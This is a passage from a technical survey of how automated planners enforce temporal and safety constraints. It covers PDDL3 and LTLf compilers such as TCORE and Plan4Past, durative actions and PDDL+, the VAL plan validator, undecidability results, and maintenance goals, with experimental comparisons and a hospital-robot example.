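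Stefan Edelkamp's 2006 compilation, the basis of the competition planner MIPS-XXL, used Büchi automata, which are designed for infinite sequences. Baier and McIlraith object that a heuristic for finite plans can't directly use a Büchi automaton's acceptance condition.

Torres and Baier (2015), in *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals*, use alternating automata to avoid the exponential growth. These automata can split into several copies that must all succeed, so they don't need a state for every combination of requirements. But the planner has to insert bookkeeping actions between the real ones to update the copies. In later tests by other researchers, bookkeeping actions made up 94.3% of the actions in the plans for one set of problems. The compiled problem is small, but its plans are very long, and the planner also has to search for the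 bookkeeping actions.

### Regression

Most PDDL3 constraints can be compiled without a general automaton. TCORE, a compiler by Bonassi and colleagues, handles `always`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before`, `sometime` and `sometime-after` by working out in advance how each action could affect each constraint.

It does this by regression. For a formula φ and an action a, the regression R(φ, a) is the condition that must hold before a for φ to hold afterwards. To compute it, TCORE replaces every fact f in φ with

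Γ(f, a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ(¬f, a))

Here Γ(f, a) is the condition under which a makes f true, and Γ(¬f, a) is the condition under which a makes f false. The replacement means that f is true after the action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action doesn't make it false. If a can be carried out in state s, φ is true in the resulting state exactly when R(φ, a) is true in s.

Take the ban on canisters in the ward, with a single canister. The formula to avoid is "robot in ward and canister on board". Driving into the ward always makes "robot in ward" true, so regression replaces that part with TRUE. It doesn't change what is on board, so "canister on board" stays as it is. The result is "canister on board", and TCORE adds its negation to the action's preconditions:

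```
(:action drive-store-to-ward
  :precondition (and (robot-at store)
                     (not (on-board canister1)))
  :effect (and (robot-at ward)
               (not (robot-at store))))
```

It treats every other action in the same way.

| Action | A canister is in the ward afterwards if | Precondition added |
|---|---|---|
| Drive into the ward from the store or the lab | The canister is on board | Canister not on board |
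| Load | The robot is in the ward | Robot not in ward |
| Unload, or drive out of the ward | Never | None |
| Open or close the gate, or drive into or out of the yard | It was there already | None |

The precondition for loading is redundant because the robot can load only in the store, but it would matter if someone later allowed loading in the ward. The actions in the last row leave the formula unchanged, so TCORE omits the check for them. If no canister was in the ward before one of these actions, none will be there afterwards.

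Weld and Etzioni's planner derived the same restriction on driving during the search, each time it considered adding a step, whereas TCORE derives it once, before the search begins.

### Constraints that need a memory

A precondition depends only on the current state, which is enough for `always`. The other four constraints also depend on earlier states, so TCORE adds monitoring atoms, extra facts that record what has happened so far. The atom "seen φ" means that φ has been true at some point. The atom "satisfied" means that the plan would meet the constraint if it ended now.

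| Constraint | TCORE blocks an action if | Update to the monitoring atom | Added to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `always` φ | φ would be false afterwards | No atom needed | Nothing |
| `at-most-once` φ | φ would become true, and "seen φ" is already true | Set "seen φ" when φ becomes true | Nothing |
| `sometime-before` φ ψ | φ would be true afterwards, and "seen ψ" is false | Set "seen ψ" when ψ becomes true | Nothing |
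| `sometime` φ | Never | Set "satisfied" when φ becomes true | "Satisfied" |
| `sometime-after` φ ψ | Never | Delete "satisfied" when φ is true and ψ false afterwards; set it when ψ is true | "Satisfied" |

TCORE sets the atoms for the initial state before planning begins. With `at-most-once` on the open gate, the robot's first opening sets "seen gate open". Closing the gate doesn't delete this atom, so the precondition on opening the gate blocks a second opening. If the hospital instead requires the gate to be closed at some point after each opening, opening it deletes "satisfied" and closing it restores the atom. The planner then treats closing the gate like any other part of the goal.

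### How TCORE performed

Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 problems adapted from the 2006 competition, using LAMA to solve the compiled versions. The competition problems expressed the relevant kinds of constraints only as preferences, so the researchers ran planners on them, collected plans that satisfied many preferences, and turned the preferences each plan satisfied into hard constraints. OPTIC, MIPS-XXL and SGPlan accept PDDL3 constraints as input, so they ran on the adapted problems without compilation. Each system had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem.

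| Domain (number of problems) | TCORE | Baier and McIlraith | OPTIC | MIPS-XXL | SGPlan | Torres and Baier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers (94) | 92 | 35 | 33 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Travelling purchaser (98) | 22 | 58 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trucks (79) | 78 | 41 | 67 | 29 | 35 | 0 |
| Openstacks (90) | 88 | 78 | 89 | 89 | 0 | 10 |
| Storage (55) | 31 | 23 | 30 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Total (416) | 311 | 235 | 228 | 143 | 50 | 19 |

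TCORE solved the most problems overall, though OPTIC was usually faster when it succeeded. OPTIC and SGPlan did poorly on problems with `sometime` or `sometime-after` and better when every constraint could be checked on an unfinished plan. TCORE's advantage may therefore be smaller for a designer who has only prohibitions.

Every problem came from a plan that satisfied its constraints, so all 416 had a solution. The experiment measures how well the systems find permitted plans, but does not test their ability to recognise when no such plan exists.

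### Avoiding a copy of every action

TCORE's weak result in the travelling purchaser domain comes from grounding, which creates a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects it could involve. An action that picks up a tower of two blocks has 9,900 copies in a problem with 100 blocks, one for each ordered pair. In several purchaser problems, TCORE never finished grounding. Baier and McIlraith's compiler avoided this step because it works on the general description of each action.

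Mantenoglou and colleagues therefore wrote two compilers that skip grounding. LiftedTCORE applies regression to general actions and adds conditions about which objects they involve. Suppose only canister 1 is banned from the ward, and a new action allows loading there. For "load canister x", LiftedTCORE derives the condition that the robot is in the ward and either x is canister 1 or canister 1 is already on board.

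The other compiler, LCC, does not use regression and adds the same preconditions and effects to every action. It detects a violation one step late, so a loaded robot can drive into the ward, but no further action is then possible. To check the last state too, LCC adds a final action that every plan must end with.

They tested both on 280 problems from the seven domains of the latest planning competition, again with LAMA.

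| | LCC | LiftedTCORE | TCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 280) | 246 | 238 | 245 |
| Average number of actions after compilation | 8 | 7 | about 21,000 |
| Average compilation time, constraints about named objects | 0.003 s | 0.023 s | 4.5 s |
| Average compilation time, constraints with "for all" or "there is" | 0.003 s | 0.081 s | 6.0 s |

TCORE's largest compiled problem had 411,000 actions. Smaller compiled descriptions barely changed the number of problems solved, because LAMA grounds the problem anyway before searching. Baier and McIlraith's compiler couldn't process two of the domains. On the 200 problems it could process, it solved 158, while LCC and TCORE each solved 173.

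For an `always` constraint, LCC is the crude method that Steinmetz and colleagues found inefficient. It checks constraints late, which often led to more search. In one domain with quantified constraints, LAMA examined about 408,000 states on average after compilation with LCC and about 220 after compilation with either version of TCORE. But LCC's formulas were shorter, so LAMA processed each state faster, and LCC still solved the most problems overall.

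The number of constraints probably matters more than this comparison suggests. The paper lists 280 constraints across the 280 problems, and only 41 of them are `always` constraints. Mantenoglou and colleagues also ran the compilers on four domains from the 2021 tests, which include problems with hundreds of constraints. TCORE solved 227 of these problems, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39, although the two newer compilers couldn't run on one domain. A general action has to include the conditions for every constraint that any of its copies might affect, and LAMA often ran out of memory while preparing the problem. TCORE adds each condition only to the copies that need it. A hospital with one or two rules could use any of the three compilers, but one with many rules would do better with TCORE if grounding is feasible.

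### Formulas about the past

LTLf formulas describe what must happen later in a plan, in steps the planner hasn't yet chosen. In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti proposed compiling formulas about the past instead. In a 2023 paper with the same main title, Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues described the resulting compiler, Plan4Past.

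Pure-past logic replaces "next" with "yesterday" (Y), which refers to the previous state, and "until" with "since" (S). "Once p" (Op) means that p is true now or was true earlier. A planner can evaluate such a formula without storing the whole trajectory, because each operator can be split into a part about the present and a part about the previous state:

- Op is equivalent to p ∨ Y(Op);
- p S q is equivalent to q ∨ (p ∧ Y(p S q)).

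Plan4Past adds one fact for each part of the constraint that refers to the previous state, and every action updates these facts. The ban on canisters in the ward becomes "no canister has ever been in the ward". Plan4Past adds just one fact for this constraint, which records whether a canister was in the ward in any earlier state. The goal requires this fact to be false and the ward to contain no canister at the end.

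The number of added facts grows at most linearly with the size of the formula, and the compiler adds no actions. The hard part is writing the formula in pure-past logic. This logic can express everything LTLf can, but the best known algorithms for translating between them take triply exponential time in the worst case. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues translated eight of the PDDL3 operators by hand, but found no easy translation for one family of nested "until" formulas from earlier experiments.

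On 152 problems, LAMA solved 122 with Plan4Past, 80 with Baier and McIlraith's method and 48 with Torres and Baier's. This comparison may favour Plan4Past, because the researchers wrote 120 of the goals in pure-past logic and then translated them into LTLf for the other compilers. Plan4Past and Torres and Baier's method both solved all 32 problems with goals that Torres and Baier had designed, but Plan4Past was roughly ten times faster.

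### Blocking a violation or making it fatal

Plan4Past lets the planner break the ban but then makes the goal unreachable, whereas TCORE prevents the violation. In *When Automata Meet Streams*, Zaman and Neary (2026) compiled constraints for robots that plan tasks and movements together, and found that the choice between these approaches can determine whether a planner can handle many constraints.

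Such a robot generates possible grasps, positions and paths during planning, so no compiler can list all objects beforehand. Zaman and Neary's compiler, SAM-TD, translates each LTLf constraint into an automaton and uses regression to build the automaton's updates into the robot's ordinary actions. It also adds a single fact, "valid", which is true at the start and required by the goal. Any action that causes an irreparable violation deletes this fact. Because no action can restore it, even a heuristic that ignores deletions detects that the goal is unreachable. The planner can then discard the branch before computing the robot's movements for it.

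In a comparison with SAM-TD, a variant that put the same conditions into preconditions ran out of time with only a few constraints in two robot environments and ran out of memory in the third. Preventing a violation often requires one of several alternatives to hold, and the planner's preprocessing program made a separate copy of the action for each combination of alternatives. With m constraints and d alternatives for each, this can produce up to dᵐ copies. TCORE avoids the largest increases because few constraints affect most copies of an action.

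In the three robot environments, each added constraint took about 30 to 80 milliseconds to compile. Most of the total time went into grounding, which the planner had to repeat whenever it couldn't find movements to match a plan.

Zaman and Neary also tested seven compilers on six ordinary PDDL3 tasks, each with five different numbers of constraints, up to 128. They limited each run to 180 seconds and 3 GiB of memory.

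| Compiler | Solved (of 30) | Average time on the 11 that all solved |
|---|---|---|
| SAM-TD | 30 | 1.88 s |
| TCORE | 30 | 2.16 s |
| Plan4Past | 30 | 2.47 s |
| Baier and McIlraith | 30 | 2.71 s |
| LCC | 22 | 1.15 s |
| LiftedTCORE | 22 | 6.77 s |
| Torres and Baier | 15 | 9.55 s |

The averages are geometric means. Four compilers solved every problem, so the test can't rank them by the number solved, and their time differences are based on 11 easy cases, each measured once. The test does confirm that LCC and LiftedTCORE perform poorly with many constraints. On the two Storage tasks, both ran out of memory with more than one constraint.

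### What a correctness proof covers

LiftedTCORE and Plan4Past both have proofs that a sequence of actions is a valid plan for the compiled problem exactly when it is a valid plan for the original. LCC has the same guarantee apart from its extra final action. The theorem for TCORE is slightly weaker, showing only that the compiled problem has a solution exactly when the original does. Zaman and Neary give a detailed argument for SAM-TD but no formal proof.

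An exact correspondence means the compiler can't let a forbidden plan through or remove a permitted one. Removing a permitted plan might make a planner report that a safe task is impossible. The proof covers only the algorithm, so a mistake in the program or the planner could still produce a bad plan. Zaman and Neary guarded against this by replaying every plan against the original problem and formulas.

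A proof that a compiler is correct also doesn't show that the formula matches the intended constraint. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues used a program to check that their pure-past and LTLf formulas for `hold-after` are equivalent. But both formulas, like Gerevini and Long's, are weaker than the operator's description. If the plan continues past the given time, they require the condition to hold in only one later state, and a correct compiler would enforce exactly that weaker rule.

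A proof also doesn't show that the domain model is correct. The precondition that TCORE adds to driving into the ward tests whether the model lists a canister as on board. If the gripper jams during unloading, the model records the robot as empty while it still holds the canister, and the robot may take the short way back through the ward. An effect missing from the model causes the same kind of failure. Suppose a designer adds an action "follow the nurse", which can lead the robot into the ward, but models it as ending in the yard. Regression finds no way for this action to break the ban, so TCORE adds no precondition. LCC wouldn't catch the violation either, because it checks the state the model predicts.

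## Conditions during durative actions and continuous change

The compilers described so far treat every action as instantaneous, so a condition can fail only in one of the states a plan passes through. Real actions take time, and a condition can also fail while they run. A gate can close on a robot that is still driving through it, or a tank can overflow between two normal readings.

### Actions that take time

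*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) extended PDDL to durative actions, which have a start, an end and a duration. An action's `at start` conditions must hold just before it begins, its `at end` conditions just before it finishes, and its `over all` conditions throughout the time between. Discrete effects can occur only at the start or the end.

Suppose the hospital robot takes four minutes to drive through the gate:

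```
(:durative-action drive-store-to-yard
  :parameters (?r - robot)
  :duration (= ?duration 4)
  :condition (and (at start (robot-at ?r store))
                  (over all (open gate)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (robot-at ?r store)))
               (at end (robot-at ?r yard))))
```

The `over all` condition, or invariant, excludes the instants at which the action starts and ends. Fox and Long chose this open interval because some conditions need to hold only between those instants. For example, a truck must stay where it is while a crane loads it, but it may drive off at the instant loading finishes. If a condition must also hold at both ends, the designer writes it three times, labelled `at start`, `over all` and `at end`.

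A plan with durative actions gives each action a start time and a duration. To check it, Fox and Long replace each durative action with two instantaneous ones, its start and its end. They then test each action's invariant midway between successive happenings while the action runs. In the following plan, a second robot waits in the store and closes the gate too early.

| Minute | What happens | Gate | Invariant of robot 1's drive |
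|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot 1 opens the gate | Open | |
| 2 | Robot 1 starts driving to the yard | Open | |
| 3 | (check) | Open | Holds |
| 4 | Robot 2 closes the gate | Closed | |
| 5 | (check) | Closed | **Violated** |
| 6 | Robot 1 reaches the yard | Closed | |

Every `at start` and `at end` condition in this plan holds, and so do the preconditions for opening and closing the gate. The plan is invalid only because the invariant check at minute 5 fails. If robot 2 closed the gate at minute 6 instead, the plan would be valid, because the invariant no longer applies at the instant the drive ends.

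If the designer adds `at end (open gate)`, robot 2 has to wait slightly longer. In PDDL2.1, an action can't use a value at the instant another action changes it. Fox and Long call this rule "no moving targets". The plan must separate the two interfering happenings by at least ε, a small positive amount of time. They argue that a plan shouldn't rely on a value at the moment it changes, since nobody can synchronise two real actions exactly.

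The same ε is the tolerance for numeric conditions, and the program that checks the plan sets its value. With a tolerance of 0.01, that program could accept a level of 10.005 where the limit is 10. A safety limit therefore needs a margin larger than the tolerance.

Durative actions can't require a condition to hold during only part of the action. Robot 1 may need the gate open only during the second minute of a four-minute drive, but `over all` requires it to stay open throughout. Fox and Long's answer was to split such an action into a chain of shorter ones. *The Case for Durative Actions*, a commentary on the language, objects that the planner must then do extra work to connect the pieces. *Temporal Planning with Intermediate Conditions and Effects* (Valentini, Micheli and Cimatti, 2019) presents a heuristic search method that accepts conditions and effects at arbitrary points within an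 action.

### Processes and events

In PDDL2.1, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so it is poorly suited to modelling a conveyor belt that carries a canister into the ward after the plan has ended. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) introduced PDDL+, which adds two kinds of change that the planner doesn't choose. A process changes a number continuously for as long as its precondition is true. An event is an instantaneous change that occurs as soon as its precondition becomes true.

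The agent can switch on the belt with an ordinary action. A process then increases the canister's distance along the belt, and an event puts the canister in the ward when the distance reaches the belt's length. The plan lists only the action. Fox and Long note that the plan may reach its goal while a process is still running.

Fox and Long define the meaning of a PDDL+ problem through a hybrid automaton, a machine in which each mode has its own equations for how numeric variables change. They add a clock that starts whenever an event's precondition is true and require the clock to stay at zero, so the event must occur before any time passes or any action occurs.

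Their main example is based on Beagle 2, a solar-powered Mars lander whose battery must never fall below a safety threshold. In one plan, the battery starts at 45% an hour before dawn and falls to about 20% at 2.95 hours after dawn, when solar power catches up with the instruments' demand. No action starts or ends at that moment, and the charge at the ends of the activities is well above the minimum, so checking only those points would miss the lowest charge.

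PDDL2.1 can simulate such background changes with artificial actions, but the planner must then place each one in the plan. Fox and Long show a plan with two real actions that needs 28 artificial ones to simulate the battery. PDDL+ is still used for such problems, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) takes its definition of a planning problem from Fox and Long.

### A violation between two happenings

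An `over all` condition must hold at every instant, but only while its action runs. PDDL3's `always` covers the whole plan but, read literally, constrains only the states at the plan's happenings, so a condition can fail between happenings without violating it.

Suppose the lab rinses a tank for six minutes. Water flows in at first, and a drain opens gradually until more flows out than in. After t minutes the level is

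h(t) = 4 + 6t − t²

and it must never exceed 10.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 4 | 9 | **12** | **13** | **12** | 9 | 4 |

The level is 4 at both ends but peaks at 13. It equals 10 when t² − 6t + 6 = 0, or t = 3 ± √3, so it exceeds the limit from about t = 1.27 to t = 4.73. If rinsing is the only action in the plan, the only happenings are its start and end. Read literally, the constraint `always (<= (level) 10)` is then satisfied, although the tank is too full for more than half the time.

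Writing the limit as an `over all` condition of the rinsing action does catch the violation, provided that the action describes the level as changing continuously:

```
:condition (over all (<= (level) 10))
:effect (and (increase (level) (* #t (net-flow)))
             (decrease (net-flow) (* #t 2)))
```

Here #t is the time since the action began, and the net flow starts at 6. PDDL2.1 requires an invariant to hold at every instant of a continuous change. But, as with hand-written preconditions, the designer has to repeat the condition in every action that could affect the level.

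If the action instead recorded only the net change at its end, that change would be zero and the invariant would appear to hold. Fox and Long recommend a more cautious discrete model, in which an action uses up a resource at its start and produces one only at its end. For a tank with an upper limit, the resource is free space. The action would claim 9 units of space at the start and return them at the end, so the planner would detect that only 6 are available. Because the model is cautious, it can also reject harmless plans, such as one that adds a little water near the end of the rinse.

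In PDDL+, the designer can cover the whole plan with a single event:

```
(:event overflow
  :precondition (and (>= (level) 10) (not (overflowed)))
  :effect (overflowed))
```

The goal then requires `overflowed` to be false. The event creates a happening at t = 1.27, whatever the agent is doing. Its precondition uses "at least 10" because there is no first instant at which the level is above 10, so the model also rejects a plan in which the level reaches 10 and then falls.

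### How VAL checks an invariant

VAL is a program that checks finished plans, written for the 2002 planning competition. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe how they extended it to continuous change. At each happening, VAL looks back over the interval since the previous one. It solves the equations for the changing quantities and rewrites each numeric invariant as a function of time that must stay positive, or at least not become negative. For the tank, the condition is

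10 − h(t) = t² − 6t + 6 ≥ 0 for all t between 0 and 6.

If the function is a straight line, checking both ends is enough. For a curve, VAL must check whether the function crosses zero in between. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) names Sturm's theorem as one reliable test. The theorem uses a sequence of polynomials that starts with the function and its derivative. Each later polynomial is the negative of the remainder from dividing the two before it. For the tank, the sequence is t² − 6t + 6, 2t − 6 and 3.

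| | t² − 6t + 6 | 2t − 6 | 3 | Changes of sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At t = 0 | 6 | −6 | 3 | 2 |
| At t = 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The number of sign changes falls by two, so the function has exactly two zeros in the interval. The level must therefore cross the limit and come back, although the function has the same value at both ends. VAL can also compute the zeros and report when the invariant holds, which here is during the first and last 1.27 minutes. A person can use the report to repair the plan, for instance by opening the drain sooner.

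Invariants that contain "or" are harder to check, because different parts of the condition may hold at different times. One of Howey and colleagues' examples, on the interval from 0 to 10, requires either that t² − 9t + 14 ≥ 0 or that t be greater than 1 and at most 8. The first part holds up to t = 2 and from t = 7 onward, and the second holds throughout the gap between them. VAL has to find the zeros of every function and test whether the resulting intervals together cover the whole period.

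The method depends on solving the equations first. Howey and colleagues prove that every quantity is a polynomial in t if no quantity's rate of change depends on that quantity, even indirectly, and no rate involves division by a changing quantity. The rinsing action meets both conditions. A tank that drains faster when it is fuller violates the first condition because its rate depends on its own level, and the solution is an exponential function.

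In 2003, Howey and Long could guarantee a result only if all change was linear, or if all change was polynomial and no invariant used a polynomial of degree above two. By 2004, VAL also handled certain exponential functions, which the model of the Beagle 2 battery required, and its developers were testing approximate numerical solutions for other functions.

*VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, from King's College London, lists version 4.1 (May 2006) as covering processes, events and trajectory constraints. PDDL3's definition doesn't require a check between happenings, so a designer who relies on `always` for a continuous quantity should first test the validator on a case like the tank.

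### What a fixed time step can miss

Many planners for continuous problems divide time into equal steps and check conditions only at the end of each, so they can miss any violation shorter than a step. With two-minute steps, such a planner would check levels of 4, 12, 12 and 4 and detect that the tank exceeds 10. If the limit were 12.9, it would miss the violation of about 38 seconds around minute 3.

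A shorter step reduces this risk but gives the planner more states to search. Some planners search with a coarse step, pass the plan to VAL, and start again with a finer step if VAL finds a violation. A coarse step can also cause the planner to miss valid plans. If a valve must close between 1.1 and 1.2 minutes after it opens, a planner that acts only on whole minutes will never find the solution.

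*Numerical Integration and Dynamic Discretization in Heuristic Search Planning over Hybrid Domains* (2017) describes FS+, a planner that adjusts its steps during the search. FS+ simulates each step in smaller pieces, checks that the invariant holds throughout each piece, and cuts the step short where it fails. For the tank with a limit of 10, it would end the first step near t = 1.27 instead of detecting the violation at minute 2.

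### Planners that choose exact times

*COLIN* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2014), a forward-search planner, avoids fixed time steps by restricting continuous change to constant rates. At each state, it builds a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities, to test whether any choice of times satisfies all the temporal and numeric constraints together.

Suppose a pump fills a tank from level 4 at 2 units per minute, a second pump later adds 1 unit per minute, and the limit is again 10. If the first pump runs alone for x minutes and both run together for y minutes, the invariant requires

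4 + 2x + 3y ≤ 10.

If another action needs both pumps for at least one minute, x can be at most 1.5. If it needs them for two and a half minutes, no times satisfy the inequalities, so the planner can discard the unfinished plan. Checking the level at the happenings is enough here, because a quantity that changes at a constant rate can't rise above the limit between two points and come back. COLIN can't handle the rinsing tank because the tank's rate of change isn't constant.

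OPTIC, a later planner by J. Benton and the two Coleses, also accepts PDDL3 constraints. According to Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala's *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3* (2024), it represents these constraints as automata, which it uses in both the search and the heuristic. It can thus combine `over all` conditions on individual actions with constraints on the whole plan.

Other planners use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula that contains arithmetic. The planner fixes the number of happenings, writes a formula stating that a valid plan with that many happenings exists, and increases the number if the solver finds no solution. For linear change, the formula needs to state each invariant only at the two ends of every interval. For a curve such as the tank's, the formula must also cover the turning point, which is at minute 3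 for the tank, or the solver must be able to check the invariant throughout the interval.

### Deadlines and other constraints on time

Researchers have tried several ways to enforce PDDL3's deadline operators, `within` and `always-within`. One uses landmarks, facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. TempLM, a planner for problems with deadlines, uses landmarks with timing information. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) studies how to apply TempLM's mechanism to PDDL3 constraints.

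A planner can use landmarks to work backward from a deadline. If the canister must be in the lab within 20 minutes, and driving there from the yard takes 4 minutes and unloading takes 1, the robot must leave the yard by minute 15. If it can't reach the yard before minute 16, the planner can rule out every plan through the yard without trying the many possible orders of the earlier actions.

*Temporal Planning with Temporal Metric Trajectory Constraints* (Micheli and Scala, 2019) introduces a formalism designed for factories, where every item must go through a series of precisely timed steps. Actions are instantaneous, and constraints on the trajectory express the timing. These constraints can apply to all objects of a kind, as in "every sample must be in the freezer at most ten minutes after it leaves the lab". Micheli and Scala's planner uses heuristic forward search. It did better than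 the alternatives on industrial problems and about as well as similar methods on familiar competition problems.

Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala extended the TCORE compiler to numbers and deadlines. Their version, NTCORE, also applies regression to arithmetic. If an action adds 2 units to a tank whose level must never exceed 10, NTCORE gives the action the precondition that the level be at most 8. For deadlines, it adds a counter τ that starts at 0 and rises by 1 with every action.

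To enforce the rule that the gate must be closed within two steps of being open, for example, NTCORE adds a number m, which is −1 when no deadline is running. When the robot opens the gate in s₂ of the yard plan, m becomes 2. Each action then requires that m be −1 or that τ − m be less than 2, and closing the gate resets m to −1. If the robot drives on to the lab instead, it reaches s₄ with τ − m = 2 and can't take any more actions. The plan can't end there either, because the goal also requires m to be −1.

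Bonassi and colleagues also wrote an optimised version, NTCORE+, which leaves out conditions for actions that can't affect a constraint. For example, an action that only lowers the level can never break an upper limit. They tested the compilers on 512 problems from nine domains, using the numeric planner ENHSP, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB. Only three domains had constraints on time.

| Domain (number of problems) | Constraints on time | NTCORE+ | OPTIC | MIPS-XXL | SGPlan |
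|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling purchaser (40) | `within` | 12 | 14 | 25 | 0 |
| Zenotravel (46) | `always-within` in half the problems | 35 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| Sailing (80) | `hold-during` in half the problems | 36 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Six others (346) | None | 268 | 41 | 23 | 24 |
| Total (512) | | 351 | 71 | 68 | 35 |

The basic NTCORE solved 289. NTCORE+ has a large overall lead, but 161 of its solutions come from a domain that OPTIC couldn't attempt because the original goals contain "or". OPTIC was also unstable on some problems with time constraints. When the researchers left out both groups, NTCORE+ solved 156 problems and OPTIC solved 55.

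NTCORE+ did less well in the travelling purchaser domain, the only one where every problem had a deadline. MIPS-XXL solved twice as many problems there as NTCORE+, and its plans had 73% fewer actions on average. Bonassi and colleagues attribute this to the planner ENHSP, which works best on problems dominated by numbers. With Metric-FF in its place, NTCORE+ solved 27 of the 40 problems, although Metric-FF did worse overall.

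NTCORE's "time" is a count of states. A one-minute loading action and a four-minute drive each add one to the count, so a ten-minute limit can't be translated directly unless all actions take equally long. The actions are also instantaneous, which excludes `over all` conditions and the tank's changing level. Bonassi and colleagues leave planning with durations to future work.

Zaman and Neary's 2026 compiler for robots has the same limitation, since LTLf also measures time in steps. It is less efficient for long deadlines, because the automaton for a deadline of t steps needs about t states, while NTCORE needs one number. Zaman and Neary show that compilation time grows linearly with the number of constraints, assuming the automata stay below a fixed size.

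*Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026) instead handles durations, translating durative actions with discrete numeric effects into PDDL+, including their `over all` conditions and the rule against moving targets. Researchers had long assumed that PDDL+ could express durative actions, but this paper gives the first formal account and proves that the translation is sound and complete. The method doesn't yet cover continuous change or a continuous model of time, so it can't handle the tank either.

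### What no program can decide

Some of these limits are permanent. As *PDDL2.1* reports, Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that planning becomes undecidable once the language includes numbers, even in the restricted form that PDDL2.1 allows. This means no program can correctly determine, for every such problem, whether a plan exists. A planner may therefore search forever for a safe way to rinse the tank when there is none. An SMT-based planner can at best rule out plans with a given number of happenings.

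Checking a finished plan is easier. A PDDL2.1 plan lists every point at which something changes discretely, so if all effects are discrete, a validator can simulate the plan and always reach an answer. Validation with continuous effects is tractable if those effects are simple linear or quadratic functions that don't interact.

In PDDL+, even checking a finished plan is undecidable, because the plan leaves out the events. Fox and Long prove this by writing an arbitrary computer program as a set of events, one for each instruction. Each event triggers the next, and the last one makes the fact "halted" true. The plan has one action, which starts the program, and the goal is "halted". The plan is valid exactly when the program halts, which no general method can determine.

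Fox and Long don't expect this to matter much in practice. If events can't trigger one another in chains, and quantities follow polynomials or certain exponential functions, a validator can simulate the plan efficiently with standard numerical methods. They consider these restrictions compatible with realistic models, including their own lander model. Tighter restrictions on the hybrid automaton also make the existence of a plan decidable.

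## Keeping a condition true when the environment interferes

A PDDL+ event occurs as soon as its precondition becomes true, so a planner can predict it. Many disturbances are harder to predict. For example, a nurse may move the hospital robot at any time, or never. The robot then needs a control function, also called a policy, rather than a fixed list of actions. This function gives an action for each state the robot might reach.

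### Holding the condition whatever happens

The example in this section adapts a six-state system from *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies* (Baral and Eiter, 2004). The robot starts in the store and should be at its charging dock. The long route has three drives, from the store to the yard, then to a porch, then to the dock. The short route has two, through the ward. The robot drives only towards the dock, but it can also wait. Two kinds of exogenous event can occur:

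- staff can take the robot from the yard, the porch or the dock back to the store;
- a visitor can switch the robot off in the ward, and it can't switch itself on again.

The strongest demand is that a condition hold whatever events occur. Some researchers, including Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne, use the word "maintenance" for this demand alone. A program can test it as follows:

1. Start with the set W of all states in which the condition is true.
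2. Remove a state from W if some event can lead from it to a state outside W, or if each of the agent's actions, including waiting, might do so.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

Suppose the condition is "the robot is on", and staff may also push the robot from the yard into the ward.

| Round | State removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ward | A visitor can switch the robot off |
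| 2 | Yard | Staff can push the robot into the ward |
| 3 | None | The robot can wait in the store, on the porch or at the dock, and events there lead only to the store |

The result is a fixpoint, meaning that another round would not change it. No event leads out of this set, and in each of its states the agent has an action that stays inside. From any state outside the set, the environment can eventually break the condition. The set is therefore the agent's winning region. In the example, it contains the store, but the robot can guarantee its safety there only by waiting forever. Without the extra event, the yard would stay in the set and the robot could safely take the long route.

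On a graph with n states, the program removes at most n of them. It needs much more computation when the safety condition requires every prefix to satisfy an LTLf formula, because each graph state must then also include the state of the formula's automaton. Aminof and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can enforce such a condition is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. For formulas in pure-past logic, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

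Many useful agents fail this test. If the condition is "the robot is at its dock", round 1 removes the dock state because staff can take the robot away, and no states remain. A customer service agent that should keep its inbox empty also fails, because any new message breaks the condition. It fails whether it answers every message promptly or answers none.

### Returning to the condition again and again

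A weaker requirement is "always eventually" (□◇), which on infinite trajectories means that the condition must become true again whenever it is lost. Control theorists call a set of start states *stabilizable* if some control function guarantees this whatever events occur, and never leaves the system in a state where nothing more can happen.

*Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with two buffers that hold up to three objects each. Objects arrive in the first buffer at unpredictable times. The agent can move an object from either buffer to the other, or process an object in the second buffer, which removes it. Keeping the first buffer empty isn't stabilizable, because a new object can arrive after every move. Keeping at most two objects there is stabilizable, because no more can arrive when the buffer holds three, so the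 agent has time to move one out.

The robot's dock is not stabilizable either, because staff could catch the robot in the yard every time. Adding "eventually" therefore doesn't solve the problem of the persistent environment, and it removes any limit on how long a repair may take. Baral and colleagues trace the difficulty to how temporal formulas are evaluated: a formula is true or false of a sequence of states, regardless of who caused the changes. It therefore can't be used to distinguish an agent that tries and is thwarted from one that doesn't try.

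### Restoring the condition within k quiet steps

Nakamura and colleagues proposed k-maintainability, a requirement that makes this distinction. The agent must restore the condition within k steps if no event occurs during those steps. Edsger Dijkstra introduced a similar idea, self-stabilization, for distributed computer systems in 1974.

The definition has these ingredients:

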